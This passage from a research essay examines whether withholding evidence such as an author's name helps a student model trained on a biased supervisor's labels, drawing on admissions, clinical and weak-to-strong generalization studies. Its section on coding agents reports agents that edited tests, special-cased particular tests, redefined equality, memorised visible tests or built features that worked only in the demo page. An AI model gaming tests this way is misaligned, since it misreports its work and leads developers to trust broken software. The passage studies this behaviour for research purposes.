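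Isley and colleagues also tried *marginalization*, in which the model scores a male and a female version of each application and takes a weighted average of the two. This generally worked better than redaction, but it had a problem related to the −0.67 in the formula. Even when the labels contained no injected bias, a model that saw only the embeddings scored women's versions higher than men's. Models with a broader set of features, including more detail about past academic performance, showed almost no such gap. The embeddings probably missed some qualities that the officers valued and that were more common among women, so gender served as a partial substitute for them. Averaging over gender then discarded true information and penalised women without justification.

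Hiding the same piece of evidence can therefore remove a lot of information or very little, depending on what else the student sees. Gender gave the model information about an applicant's score when it had only embeddings, but almost none once it also had a detailed academic record.

In their preferred method, Isley and colleagues gave the admissions model only the 396 measures. Of these, 335 describe the academic record, 39 the letters of recommendation, 14 the essays and 8 the applicant's work history. A language model read each application and filled in the measures, none of which states the applicant's gender. The admissions model showed virtually no gender gap. At every level of injected bias, it admitted a stronger and more gender-balanced class than models that used redaction, marginalization or untreated embeddings.

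Withholding doesn't explain all of that advantage. The 396 measures also won when b was zero and there was no bias in favour of men to remove, so part of their lead must come from describing the applicants better than the embeddings did. Comparing the 396 measures alone with the same measures plus the embeddings is a cleaner test of withholding, and the measures alone did better there too.

The restricted model lost so little information partly because the team built the measures with the admissions staff whose scores served as the ground truth, after studying their guidelines and sitting in on committee discussions. A research institute that wants to know whether reports are correct would find this harder, because its reviewers can list what they look for, but that list may omit some of what makes a report correct.

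Even a good list leaves some bias behind. For example, Isley and colleagues note that if women do more public service and the labels are biased against women, a model will learn to give public service too little weight. This effect seems to have been small in their data, since the balance of men and women hardly changed as the injected bias grew.

### Coding agents that can't see the tests

Coding agents are models that write, run and revise software with little human oversight. Developers usually judge the result with tests, which are short programs that check the software's behavior. A test suite therefore acts as a kind of supervisor. It contains a lot of accurate information about what the developer wants, but it also has mistakes and gaps that an agent can exploit. The experiments in this area hide the tests from an already trained agent while it works. No student learns from biased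 labels in these experiments, but they do measure how useful the hidden evidence is.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the agents to follow the instructions, so an agent could pass only by disobeying them. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of these tasks, drawn from real software projects. Some agents edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer, or redefined what it means for two values to be equal.

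When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, passes on the impossible tasks fell to near zero. The agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, whose tests were sound. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored their performance on the original tasks, though it did not stop their other tricks. This restriction helped most with agents such as Claude Opus 4.1, whose main trick was to edit the tests.

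A related choice is whether to let an agent submit several times and see which tests failed. Averaged over the models, this feedback raised the share of ordinary tasks solved from 80% to 83% and the share of impossible tasks passed from 33% to 38%. If an exploited test does as much harm as a solved task does good, the feedback is worth giving unless more than three eighths of a developer's tasks have contradictory tests, and few developers have tests that bad. But an exploited test may do much more harm than a missed solution, because the developer believes that the software works.

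Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, gave five smaller models 148 hard programming tasks. On the first attempt, the models solved between 15.5% and 24.4% of the tasks from the description alone, and between 37.2% and 54.7% when the prompt also contained the tests. The second range includes runs in which the prompt told the models not to use the tests, so that instruction was not equivalent to withholding them. Because the researchers scored the answers with the same tests, the gain combines what the models learned about the task with any fitting of their code to those tests.

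*Building to the Test* separates these better, because it judges the software by more than its test score. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library for another programming framework. A suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour inside a demonstration page. The agents never saw the test code. In six runs they had no access to the suite, and in twelve they could run it and learn which tests failed.

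In the six runs without access, the agents built real libraries but missed between 33 and 74 of the behaviours, scoring between 148 and 189. In eleven of the other twelve runs, the agent used the suite and scored 221 or 222. In seven of these eleven, at least one major function, such as sorting or selecting rows, worked only in the demonstration page, and the library's own version was unused or missing. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by switching off the resizing code in the libraries from two runs that had passed all 29 tests for resizing columns. Twelve tests then failed in one run, and all 29 still passed in the other. In the twelfth run with access, the agent never ran the suite. It built a real library and scored 161.

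The tests in this study contain no errors, so hiding them removes no wrong information. They mislead the developer because none of them checks whether the page uses the library. In four of its six runs with access to the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 achieved a perfect score and built a library that the page really used, which is better than either agent managed without the tests. GPT-5.5 never did both. Hiding the tests would therefore have done more harm with Claude than with GPT-5.5, much as hiding an author's name helps less when the student already resists its supervisor's errors. Even Claude's four good runs lacked the packaging file and the agent's own tests, which it had included in every run without the suite. With 18 runs on a single task, these differences between agents are only suggestive.

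The benchmark *SpecBench* (2026) found that every model tested could pass all the visible tests on every task, but their software did worse on tests they had not seen. In some cases an agent had memorised the visible tests in a lookup table, and in others the features worked separately but not together. Another benchmark, *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), compares agents that could see the tests from earlier stages of a project with agents that could not. The visible tests protected earlier features from accidental damage and also revealed names and conventions that the later tests relied on. This protection helps anyone who uses the software, while knowing the names mostly helps an agent pass the next tests, and counting passed tests does not separate the two benefits.

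### How much the hidden evidence was worth

The outcome of these experiments depended on how much the hidden evidence added to the evidence that remained, which can differ greatly from how much it indicated on its own. A keyword alone gave the right topic for 68% to 89% of documents, so it was strong evidence. But a long news article contains hundreds of other words about the same topic, so hiding the keyword from the classifier that chose the labels lost little information. Gender, by contrast, was weak evidence about merit to begin with, and the 396 measures made it redundant.

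| Hidden evidence | True information it added to the rest | Result of hiding it |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords in long documents | Little, because other words indicate the same topic | Better choice of labels |
| Keywords in short film reviews | Probably more, because few other words remain | No clear gain |
| Past spending, age, sex and race of patients | Some, at least from age | More high-need patients found |
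| Applicants' gender, for a model with the 396 measures | Almost none | More accurate scores and a stronger class |
| Applicants' gender, for a model with only embeddings | Some, as a substitute for missing qualities | Better than leaving it in when the bias was large, but with unfair losses for women |
| Software tests | A great deal | Less exploitation, but less working software |

These cases are not representative of what a developer might want to hide. Dong and colleagues already knew that the keyword caused the labelling errors, and the admissions team chose both the bias and the truth. Only the software tests carried a lot of true information that the agents could not easily find elsewhere, and hiding them did obvious harm. None of these studies trained a student on labels from a supervisor that relied too heavily on evidence of that kind, such as reviewers who overrate a replication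 by a second laboratory. The half-slope rule applies to such a student, but these experiments did not test it.

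## Can the comparison be made without knowing the truth?

Researchers had the truth or a stand-in for it for the patients and the applicants. An institute usually has only its reviewers' marks, but it can often get the missing information from a modest number of trusted labels, meaning reports whose correctness it has established independently of the reviewers.

### What the marks alone reveal

The institute can train one student with the name and one without. Their predictions estimate f and g, the reviewers' average marks for a text by one kind of author and by all authors. Multiplying out the earlier formula for the net gain from withholding gives

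net gain = E[(f − g)²] − 2 E[(f − g)Y].

We can compute the first term from the marks alone, and it is 0.0625 in the running example. The second term contains Y, which we can't get from the marks, however many we collect.

Li and Cai prove that the comparison cannot always be made without knowing the truth, using an example simplified here to one supervisor. Three coins, u, z and v, each come up +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is 2u + z + v, and the student sees u and z but not v. The truth is either ½u + v or the negative of that. The inputs, the labels and the trained student are identical in both cases. In the first case, the truth moves with v just as the label does, so the slope is 1, and the student's squared error is 1 higher than the supervisor's. In the second, the slope is −1, and the student's error is 3 lower. Any method that chooses between the student and the supervisor without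 trusted labels will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

### Why agreement with the reviewers misleads

Developers usually choose between models by setting aside some labelled data and keeping the model that predicts those labels better. Here the set-aside labels are more of the reviewers' marks. With enough training data, the full-view student always predicts these marks at least as well as the student that doesn't see the name, because the name helps predict them. Its advantage in squared error is E[(f − g)²], which is never negative.

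In the running example, the full-view student matches 75% of the reviewers' marks but is right only 55% of the time, while the restricted student matches 65% and is right 60% of the time. The marks would be the same if well-known authors were right 85% of the time and unknown authors 35%, but then the institute should keep the author's name. The test on set-aside marks gives the same result in both cases, so it can't show whether to keep the name.

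In the arrest simulation by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues, the model that used the neighbourhood predicted arrests better at every strength of the link between neighbourhood and offending, including those at which it predicted offending worse.

A reference set can also share the students' errors in less visible ways. *False Confidence* (2026) scored one model's outlines of the cervical spine twice on the same 76 images. On an overlap measure from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.897 against experts' outlines and 0.973 against outlines from another model that had learned partly from the same expert labels. With the second set of outlines, the gap between the best-served and worst-served age groups shrank from 2.7 points to 0.6, and the conclusion about whether the model was fair reversed. The institute will probably make the same mistake if it uses a model trained on its reviewers' marks to supply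 the "truth".

### Estimating the slope with trusted labels

With some trusted labels, the institute can estimate the slope directly:

1. Set aside the reports that will get trusted labels and train both students on the marks for the others, so that neither student can have memorised a mark it will later have to predict.
2. Establish Y, whether the finding is correct, for each report set aside.
3. Compute f − g and Y − g for each of these reports. Subtracting g removes most of the difference between reports that read well and reports that read badly, so the comparison is among reports with similar text.
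4. Fit a straight line predicting Y − g from f − g. If its slope is clearly below one half, hide the name. If it is clearly above, keep it.

The number of trusted labels needed to put the estimate two standard errors from one half is

n = 4 × (variance of Y that the line leaves unexplained) / (E[(f − g)²] × (slope − ½)²).

In the running example this is 4 × 0.2375 / (0.0625 × 0.09), or about 170. The table gives the number for other cases, with half of the reports in each group.

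| Share reviewers pass in each half | Share correct in each half | Slope | Trusted labels needed | Net gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 40% | 55% and 65% | −0.2 | 31 | 0.0875 |
| 90% and 40% | 65% and 55% | 0.2 | 169 | 0.0375 |
| 90% and 40% | 70% and 50% | 0.4 | 1,472 | 0.0125 |
| 90% and 10% | 80% and 20% | 0.75 | 64 | −0.0800 |

The last row could describe a second laboratory's result that reviewers slightly overrate. Its slope is closer to one half than the running example's, but it needs only about 65 labels because the marks move further, which makes the slope easier to estimate. The third row needs far more labels, but a wrong choice there would also do the institute less harm.

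These counts are minimums. Estimates vary from sample to sample, so with 170 labels the running example's estimate would be at least two standard errors below one half in only about 50% of samples. Raising that to 80% takes about 340 labels in the running example and about 130 in the last row.

The institute could instead score both students on the trusted labels and compare their squared errors. In the running example, this also takes about 170 labels. It measures the students as they are, including any resistance to the reviewers' errors, and works with other scoring rules. The slope also shows how close the decision is to changing.

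The institute can save labels by checking only reports where f and g differ. Where they are equal, the two students give the same answer, so a trusted label adds nothing to the comparison. If the name affects the marks on only a quarter of the reports, a random sample of all reports needs about 675 labels, whereas a random sample of the affected quarter needs the original 170.

The institute should check reports that failed as well as those that passed, since reviewers may have failed sound work. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which studies regressions that use AI-made labels, recommends auditing both the cases the label flagged and those it did not. In its application, correcting the missed cases removed all the bias, while correcting the false alarms removed none. It also requires auditors to work without seeing the outcome under study. The institute's checkers should likewise not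 see the author's name or the reviewers' mark, or the trusted labels may reflect the same prejudice the institute is trying to detect.

Testing many pieces of evidence on the same trusted labels raises the number of labels needed. In simulations by Li and Cai, getting the sign of every comparison right nine times in ten took 100 to 110 labels when the comparisons were duplicates, however many there were. When the comparisons were unrelated, it took 175 labels for two comparisons and 749 for 256.

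If the institute then hides whichever evidence has the lowest estimated slope, that estimate will tend to be too low, because choosing the lowest favours estimates that are low by chance. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) describes the same problem when researchers choose among prompts. It recommends using 10–20% of the trusted labels for exploration and 40–60% for choosing among fixed candidates, and keeping 20–30% untouched for the final estimate.

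### Deciding without trusted labels

Without trusted labels, the institute can still work out how large the true gap between well-known and unknown authors would have to be for withholding to be wrong. In the running example, the reviewers' marks differ by 50 points between the two groups, so withholding is wrong only if well-known authors are right more often by over 25 points. The institute can therefore withhold if it is confident that the true gap is below 25 points, even if it doesn't know the exact figure.

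Li and Cai show more generally that if the truth moves with W by at most ρ (as a root mean square), the net gain differs from E[(f − g)²] by at most 2ρ√E[(f − g)²]. With ρ at 5 points, the gain in the running example is between 0.0375 and 0.0875, so withholding helps whichever way the truth moves. This conclusion depends on the assumed limit ρ being correct.

Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, used this kind of sensitivity analysis on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Its scores had appeared equally well calibrated for Black and white defendants when judged by rearrests. They asked how many white defendants must have reoffended without being caught for that finding to be overturned. Twenty would be enough if all had the same score, and thirty if the method limited how far their scores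 could cluster. The analysis assumes no false arrests and, for simplicity, that the data record all reoffending by Black defendants.

Their results also show that a developer can conclude little without stronger assumptions. The tool's AUC for white defendants was about 0.69 when measured by rearrests. If another 12% of them had reoffended without being detected, the AUC for actual reoffending could be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.84.

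Another option is to simulate the truth, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did for felony arrests. They varied the neighbourhood's effect on offending but chose the effects of age and past arrests to match a regression of future *arrests*. Their simulated truth therefore depends on what the student sees in roughly the same way as the biased label does. This is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes away most of the remaining bias, and a developer who doubts the assumption should also vary the effects of age and past arrests.

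A developer can also make a causal argument, as Isley and colleagues did with a diagram in which the officers' scores depend almost entirely on the 396 measures. If the diagram is right, nothing else in an application predicts the true score once the measures are known, so the slope for everything else is zero. If the measures omit a quality that the withheld evidence indicates, the slope is not zero and may exceed one half.

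Using several supervisors doesn't remove the need for such assumptions. Statistical methods can infer each supervisor's reliability from how often the supervisors agree, provided their errors are unrelated, but reviewers who admire the same famous names make the same errors. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026), which develops a method of this kind, recommends collecting some trusted labels when there is serious doubt that the errors are unrelated. It adds that a small trusted sample may fail to reveal that they are related. Li and Cai show that even when the condition holds in the form that applies to a student, the developer can't tell whether the student outperforms its supervisor.

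### When trusted labels cover only the easy cases

The main objection to relying on trusted labels is that they are scarce and usually come from the inputs that are easiest to check. An institute can confirm a short calculation in an afternoon but may never recheck a long field study. The slope among the reports it can check may not apply to the others.

Doctors can confirm certain blockages of blood flow to the heart only by an invasive test, which they give to selected patients. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on the electrocardiograms of tested patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass. Among tested patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, the models predicted major cardiac events in the next 30 days worse than chance, with AUCs between 0.381 and 0.478.

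Their explanation is that doctors test a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as symptoms. Tested patients with normal ECGs therefore often have disease that an ECG can't detect, and a model learns to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. The two groups were judged by different outcomes, which could explain some of the drop. However, models trained only on forms of the disease that show up on an ECG still had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709.

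The same kind of selection could distort the slope. Suppose laboratories recheck well-known authors' reports at random but recheck unknown authors' reports mainly when someone suspects a mistake. Then 65% of the rechecked reports by well-known authors might be correct, but only 35% of those by unknown authors. The estimated slope would be 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the institute would keep a name that it should hide. Collecting more labels in the same way would only make the institute more confident in the wrong decision.

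Even so, trusted labels on easy cases can reveal a gross mismatch there. If the truth moves in the opposite direction to the marks, as in the first row of the table, about 30 labels will show it. If reviewers misjudge fame on reports that anyone could check, the institute has good reason to distrust their judgment of fame on the rest, unless it has some reason to expect better judgment there. A reassuring result on easy reports is weaker evidence, because reviewers may rely on the name only when they can't follow the work.

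Some evidence suggests that lessons from easier data carry over. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network on questions with known answers to predict when a weak model's answer was right, then used it to choose training labels for other question sets. On multiple-choice questions, students trained on the chosen labels did about as well as or better than students trained on correct answers in six of eight settings. The network transferred poorly when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. It also predicted whether single answers were right, not how the truth changes with withheld evidence.

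The better remedy is to draw the reports to check at random, with known probabilities, from all those the student will face, and to give more weight to the kinds that were less likely to be drawn. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) proves for a similar design that even a labeller who knows the true labels and tries to mislead cannot bias the estimate, only increase the number of labels needed. The institute then has to establish the truth for every report it draws, because dropping the hard ones would bring back the selection bias. A small sample may also miss a rare kind of report. If one report in a hundred is of that kind, 170 random labels will include none of them about 18% of the time.

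## Does the trade get worse on hard inputs?

Trusted labels mostly come from inputs that are easy to check, so an institute that has measured the slope on them still needs to know whether hiding the name helps on hard inputs. That depends on what makes an input hard. A report may be hard for the student to judge because its text gives little sign of whether the finding is correct, for example when it leaves out the method. It may be hard for the reviewers because the evidence they rely on is poor, for example when the author has no track record. It may be hard for both. It may also mislead its readers, for example when a faulty analysis looks just like a standard one.

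Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, divide the errors in human labels in a related way. Some errors come from the item, and even skilled, careful labellers share them. Others come from the labeller, such as from a lack of expertise, or from the occasion, such as from tiredness. The paper reports evidence of all three in labels for a language task. Collecting more marks per report averages out errors from tiredness but not those from the item's difficulty, and hiding the name removes these shared errors only if the name causes them.

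### Weak text and weak evidence

Suppose that half of all reports are correct. The text of each report gives the student a score that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and correct reports score 2 points higher on average than incorrect ones. The author's reputation gives a second score of the same kind, but with a gap of only 1 point. The two scores are unrelated among correct reports and among incorrect ones. The reviewers can't follow the text, so they judge by reputation alone and pass every report whose reputation score is above the midpoint.

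A judge who uses one score, with the cut-off halfway across the gap, is right with probability Φ(gap/2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. This is 84.1% for the text, which has a gap of 2, and 69.1% for reputation, which has a gap of 1. An ideal judge with both scores can combine them into one with a gap of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24, and is right 86.8% of the time.

The full-view student sees the reputation score, which determines every mark, so it learns to copy the reviewers and, like them, is right 69.1% of the time. The restricted student sees only the text. The reviewers are right equally often on correct and incorrect reports, so among reports with a given text score they pass more than half exactly when more than half are correct. With enough marks, the restricted student therefore learns the right cut-off and is right 84.1% of the time.

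The table shows what happens when one or both of the scores become four times weaker.

| What is weak | Gap in text score | Gap in reputation score | Restricted student | Full-view student | Best possible with both | Gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 86.8% | 15 points |
| The text | 0.5 | 1 | 59.9% | 69.1% | 71.2% | −9 points |
| The reputation | 2 | 0.25 | 84.1% | 55.0% | 84.3% | 29 points |
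| Both | 0.5 | 0.25 | 59.9% | 55.0% | 61.0% | 5 points |

In this example, hiding the name improves accuracy whenever the text is a stronger signal than the reputation. If only the text weakens, hiding the name goes from a large gain to a large loss. If only the reputation weakens, the gain nearly doubles. If both weaken by the same factor, the text is still the stronger signal, so hiding the name still helps, but the gain is a third as large. An institute that knows only that its reviewers do badly on some kind of report can't tell which of these cases it is in.

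The restricted student needs more marks when the reviewers' evidence is weak. For a report whose text makes it almost certainly correct, the reviewers' pass rate falls from 69% to 55%, which is 5 points above one half instead of 19. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of marks, so the student needs about 15 times as many to find the cut-off equally well.

The scoring rule also matters, as in the running example. Reviewers who answer only yes or no teach the full-view student to be certain about every report. When the text is weak, it is wrong about 31% of them, so its squared error is 0.31, against 0.24 for the restricted student. Hiding the name therefore still helps under squared error, even though it lowers accuracy. If the reviewers instead gave the probability that the reputation score justifies, the full-view student's squared error would fall to 0.20, and the institute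 should keep the name whether it scores by accuracy or squared error.

### Averages can hide a loss

Most collections mix easy and hard reports. In the running example, hiding the name lowers squared error by 0.0375. Suppose the collection also contains long field studies, which are hard to judge from the text unless you were there. Well-known authors get 80% of these right and unknown authors 20%, while the reviewers pass 90% of the studies by well-known authors and 10% of those by unknown authors. Here the slope is 0.75, and hiding the name raises squared error by 0.08.

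| Share of field studies | Slope over all reports | Net gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.0375 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 0.0258 |
| 20% | 0.41 | 0.0140 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.0023 |
| 40% | 0.55 | −0.0095 |

Hiding the name on every report works better on average than showing it on every report, as long as field studies make up less than about 32% of the collection. The overall slope correctly reflects this average, but the student still does much worse on every field study when the name is hidden. If field studies make up 20% of the collection, hiding the name everywhere gains 0.014 over showing it everywhere, while hiding it only on reports that aren't field studies would gain 0.03.

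The mix of reports can also change after the institute decides whether to hide the name. If field studies are 10% of the reports it checks but 40% of the reports it later gives the student, the institute will have good evidence for hiding the name, but hiding it will make the results worse. A random sample of 170 trusted labels from the first mix would contain only about 17 field studies, and estimating the slope among field studies takes about 65.

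To treat hard reports separately, the institute has to recognise them, and people's sense of difficulty is a poor guide to what is difficult for models. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty of questions in six benchmarks from the answers of thousands of language models. They used item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability together. Most correlations between these estimates and human measures, such as grade level, expert ratings and the number of reasoning steps, were close to zero. The highest was 0.56, for answer length in one set of mathematics problems, but the correlation for answer length in another benchmark was −0.28.

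Models are also poor at judging which problems they will find difficult. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) asked language models to rate problems from a graduate economics exam without solving them. The models got about 67% right in each of the two quarters they rated easiest, 59% in the next and 38% in the hardest. They could pick out the very hard problems, but their ratings hardly tracked their success on the rest.

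### Do supervisors make more systematic errors on hard inputs?

In the bell-curve example, weak evidence makes the reviewers' marks noisier but doesn't bias them toward the wrong answer. Real supervisors may instead agree on a wrong answer.

Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, describes a 1976 experiment in which people matched pairs of opposites from languages they had never heard of, such as "tuun" and "luk", with English pairs such as "deep" and "shallow". He included many items that he expected most people to get wrong. People who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly on items that most people got right, but less confident on items that most people got wrong. Koriat (2008), in *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers*, found the same reversal in general-knowledge questions, and Koriat (2018), in *When Reality Is Out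 of Focus*, found it across 16 experiments in several domains.

His explanation is that people sample the considerations that come to mind and feel confident when these agree. Confidence therefore measures how consistently a question leads people to the same answer, which is usually but not always the right one. An institute that trusts its most confident or most unanimous marks will keep the misleading reports along with the easy ones.

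These experiments show that there are questions most people get wrong without any warning that they are wrong. They don't show that harder questions produce more systematic errors. Koriat sorted the questions by whether the majority was wrong, so the wrong answers in the majority-wrong group were bound to be consistent. He also notes that most people tend to be right on questions sampled to represent everyday life.

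Language models that act as supervisors also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong options are tempting.

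*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds the same pattern in questions without answer options, where models make rough estimates of unknown quantities. A model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around that model's average, but different models' averages were off in the same direction on the same questions. Across 105 pairs of models, these errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 on measures less sensitive to extreme values. In one comparison, averaging 15 models left the bias as large as before, whereas it would have shrunk almost fourfold if the errors had been independent.

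The errors that models share might be no worse on hard questions than on others, and there is little direct evidence of a difference. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the mistakes of 130 models overlap beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. The overlap rose with the models' ability. But it was nearly the same at every level of question difficulty, judged by how many models answered correctly, and rose only slightly on the hardest questions. In *RELIC* (2025), models decided whether a string of symbols obeys a given set of grammar rules. Most models found the same examples hard, and this agreement increased modestly as the rules and strings grew more complex.

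*Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) reports a stronger pattern, but it is weaker evidence. The paper examined questions that a model had answered in two languages. The two answers agreed in 11,401 cases, and both were wrong in 225 of these. The shared wrong answers were concentrated on hard questions. Models make more mistakes of every kind on hard questions, so some concentration would appear even if the mistakes were unrelated.

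None of these comparisons separates evidence-driven error from remaining bias, because all the models read the same input. Mistakes that come from the text are remaining bias. When reviewers can't follow a difficult text and rely on the name instead, their errors are mostly evidence-driven. Hard reports could therefore increase either kind of error.

Misleading evidence may even do less harm on hard inputs. *Wrong and More Confident* also added an irrelevant but tempting detail to the economics problems, and this lowered accuracy most on the problems that the models had rated easy. The models were already failing most of the problems they rated hardest, so their accuracy on those had less room to fall. The detail appeared only when the models answered the questions, and no student trained on the resulting mistakes, so the finding applies to supervisors and only indirectly to students.

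### Can students carry easy lessons to hard inputs?

A supervisor's marks on easy inputs may teach the student what it needs for the hard ones. In the bell-curve example, a student that learns to read the text by training on reports whose authors have clear reputations can use that skill on reports whose authors don't, so it doesn't need 15 times as many marks on the second group.

Oh and colleagues describe this mechanism in theory. In their model, an input can contain an easy signal, a hard signal or both. The supervisor can't use the hard signal, so it guesses at random on inputs that contain nothing else. On inputs with both, it uses the easy signal to answer correctly, and the student learns from those labels that the hard signal goes with the same answer. Their guarantee that the student will beat its supervisor requires enough of these mixed inputs. Their student sees the whole input,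 but a student that can't see the author's name learns in the same way, with the name as the easy signal and the text as the hard one. If well-known authors never write the most technical reports, few of the supervisor's marks will help the student learn to read those reports.

Experiments on whether this transfer happens in practice began with students trained on correct labels. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles and tested them on hard ones, using difficulty ratings based on how often people solved each puzzle. Models trained on puzzles rated below cut-offs between 800 and 1,300 often improved on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 and above, they did about as well as the same models without this training, or slightly worse. On language tasks, training on harder examples generally helped, although large models trained only on easy examples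 often did well.

Kordi and colleagues sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine. The gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On one broad benchmark of professional knowledge, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on the nearby groups, but its performance dropped quickly from the sixth group onward. When the gap was large enough, training sometimes left the model worse than before, whether it had trained on easy questions and was tested on hard ones or the reverse.

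They conclude that earlier work, including a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues in which easy training data worked almost as well as hard data, may have overestimated the transfer. But their own training groups were small, with about 75 to 525 questions each on five of the six benchmarks, so a lack of training data may explain some of the missing transfer. The largest model they trained had 14 billion parameters, which is also small by current standards.

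The training method also seems to matter. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* uses plain supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning-type problems and tested them on larger ones. Every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved results on the larger problems, and reinforcement learning did best, but when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the change was close to zero or negative. The student may therefore be able to handle a hard report that is a longer version of an easy one, but may fail on one that requires an unfamiliar kind of argument.

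Transfer can also depend on whether the student knows what standard to apply. *MetaLint* (2025) trained a model to find violations of programming conventions that an automatic tool can detect, then tested it on conventions that are harder to check. Each training example included a description of the convention. When the experimenters replaced the descriptions in the same 50,000 examples with a general request to find problems in the code, the model scored zero on the hard conventions. The scoring was strict, which may exaggerate the contrast. Still, reviewers' marks without stated criteria resemble the training examples without descriptions.

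A developer might respond to unreliable marks on hard reports by discarding them, but discarding too many can make the student worse. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a weak model answer each mathematics problem ten times, and kept the problem for training only if enough of the answers agreed. Stricter thresholds made the remaining labels more accurate, but the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-point scale, and the share of problems on counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. As the threshold rose, the student improved at first and then got worse. They recovered some of the loss by having the trained student answer the discarded problems and adding its consistent answers to the training data. On one benchmark, this raised a student's accuracy from 80.3% to 81.5%.

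*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) similarly reports that students learning from a stronger teacher model generally did worse when trained only on very easy or only on very hard problems than when trained on a varied mixture.

Goel and colleagues come closest to showing how a student trained on a weak supervisor's labels performs on each kind of hard input. They trained 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 language tasks with two possible answers, then sorted the test questions by whether the weak supervisor answered correctly and whether a copy of the strong student trained on correct labels did.

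| Who got the question right | Accuracy of the student trained on weak labels |
|---|---|
| Both | About 97% |
| Only the strong model trained on correct labels | 72% |
| Only the weak supervisor | 42% |
| Neither | About 12% |

The student usually overcame its supervisor's mistakes when its own abilities were enough and usually failed when it needed the supervisor's knowledge. When both models were wrong, the student was almost always wrong too. Sorting questions by the models' mistakes exaggerates these contrasts because some mistakes are due to chance. Goel and colleagues found that retraining a model on a different random half of the correct labels changed about a tenth of its answers, which could account for most of the 12%. The supervisor and student read the same text, so the results reflect differences in ability, not evidence.

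### An experiment that would settle the question

The direct tests of withholding, on patients and on applicants, compared students over all cases together, not by difficulty. The classifiers trained on keyword labels provide some evidence about difficulty. Hiding the keywords improved the choice of labels for long documents but not for short film reviews, which contain little text besides the keywords. This agrees with the bell-curve example, but the collections also differed in subject, number of topics and error rate.

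A better experiment would measure the two sources of difficulty separately. The researcher would need a task with known answers and a supervisor that overrates an informative piece of evidence. They would train one model on the visible part of each input and another on only the withheld evidence, both with correct labels, to estimate how much each part reveals about the answer. Both models should learn from separate examples. Sorting inputs by the supervisor's actual mistakes would guarantee that the supervisor looked bad on the "hard" ones.

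The researcher would then divide the test inputs into three levels on each measure, giving nine groups, and train a full-view and a restricted student on the supervisor's labels. The researcher would also train a second pair on correct labels to measure the information loss in each group. An 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the running example's requires about 340 test inputs per group, or about 3,000 in total, and a group near the break-even point would need many more. Repeating the training with only the easy groups would test whether the students generalize to the hard ones.

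If the bell-curve example is a good guide, withholding evidence should improve accuracy less, and eventually reduce it, as the visible part of the input gets weaker, but improve it more as the supervisor's evidence gets weaker. An experiment that ranked inputs on a single scale of difficulty would mix these two trends and could find no change.

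## Can a student avoid the bias without losing the evidence?

Hiding the author's name also hides any real evidence it provides, which is a lot on some hard reports. In the running example, an ideal student would answer 65% for well-known authors and 55% for unknown ones. The full-view student answers 90% and 40%, and the restricted student answers 65% for both. Several training methods are designed to get closer to the ideal by letting the developer use the name but limiting what the student learns about it from the reviewers' marks.

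### Teaching a second model to read the name

A restricted student can't see names, but its answers can still show which authors tend to write sound reports. If it rates well-known authors' reports higher on average, a second model can learn that link from its answers without learning how reviewers react to a famous name.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) turns this idea into an algorithm called Stable Feature Boosting. It addresses classifiers that have to work in new settings, where some features keep the same relationship to the truth and others don't. The stable features correspond to X and the unstable ones to W. The algorithm has four steps:

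1. Train a classifier on X alone and calibrate it, so that about 80% of the cases to which it gives 80% are positive.
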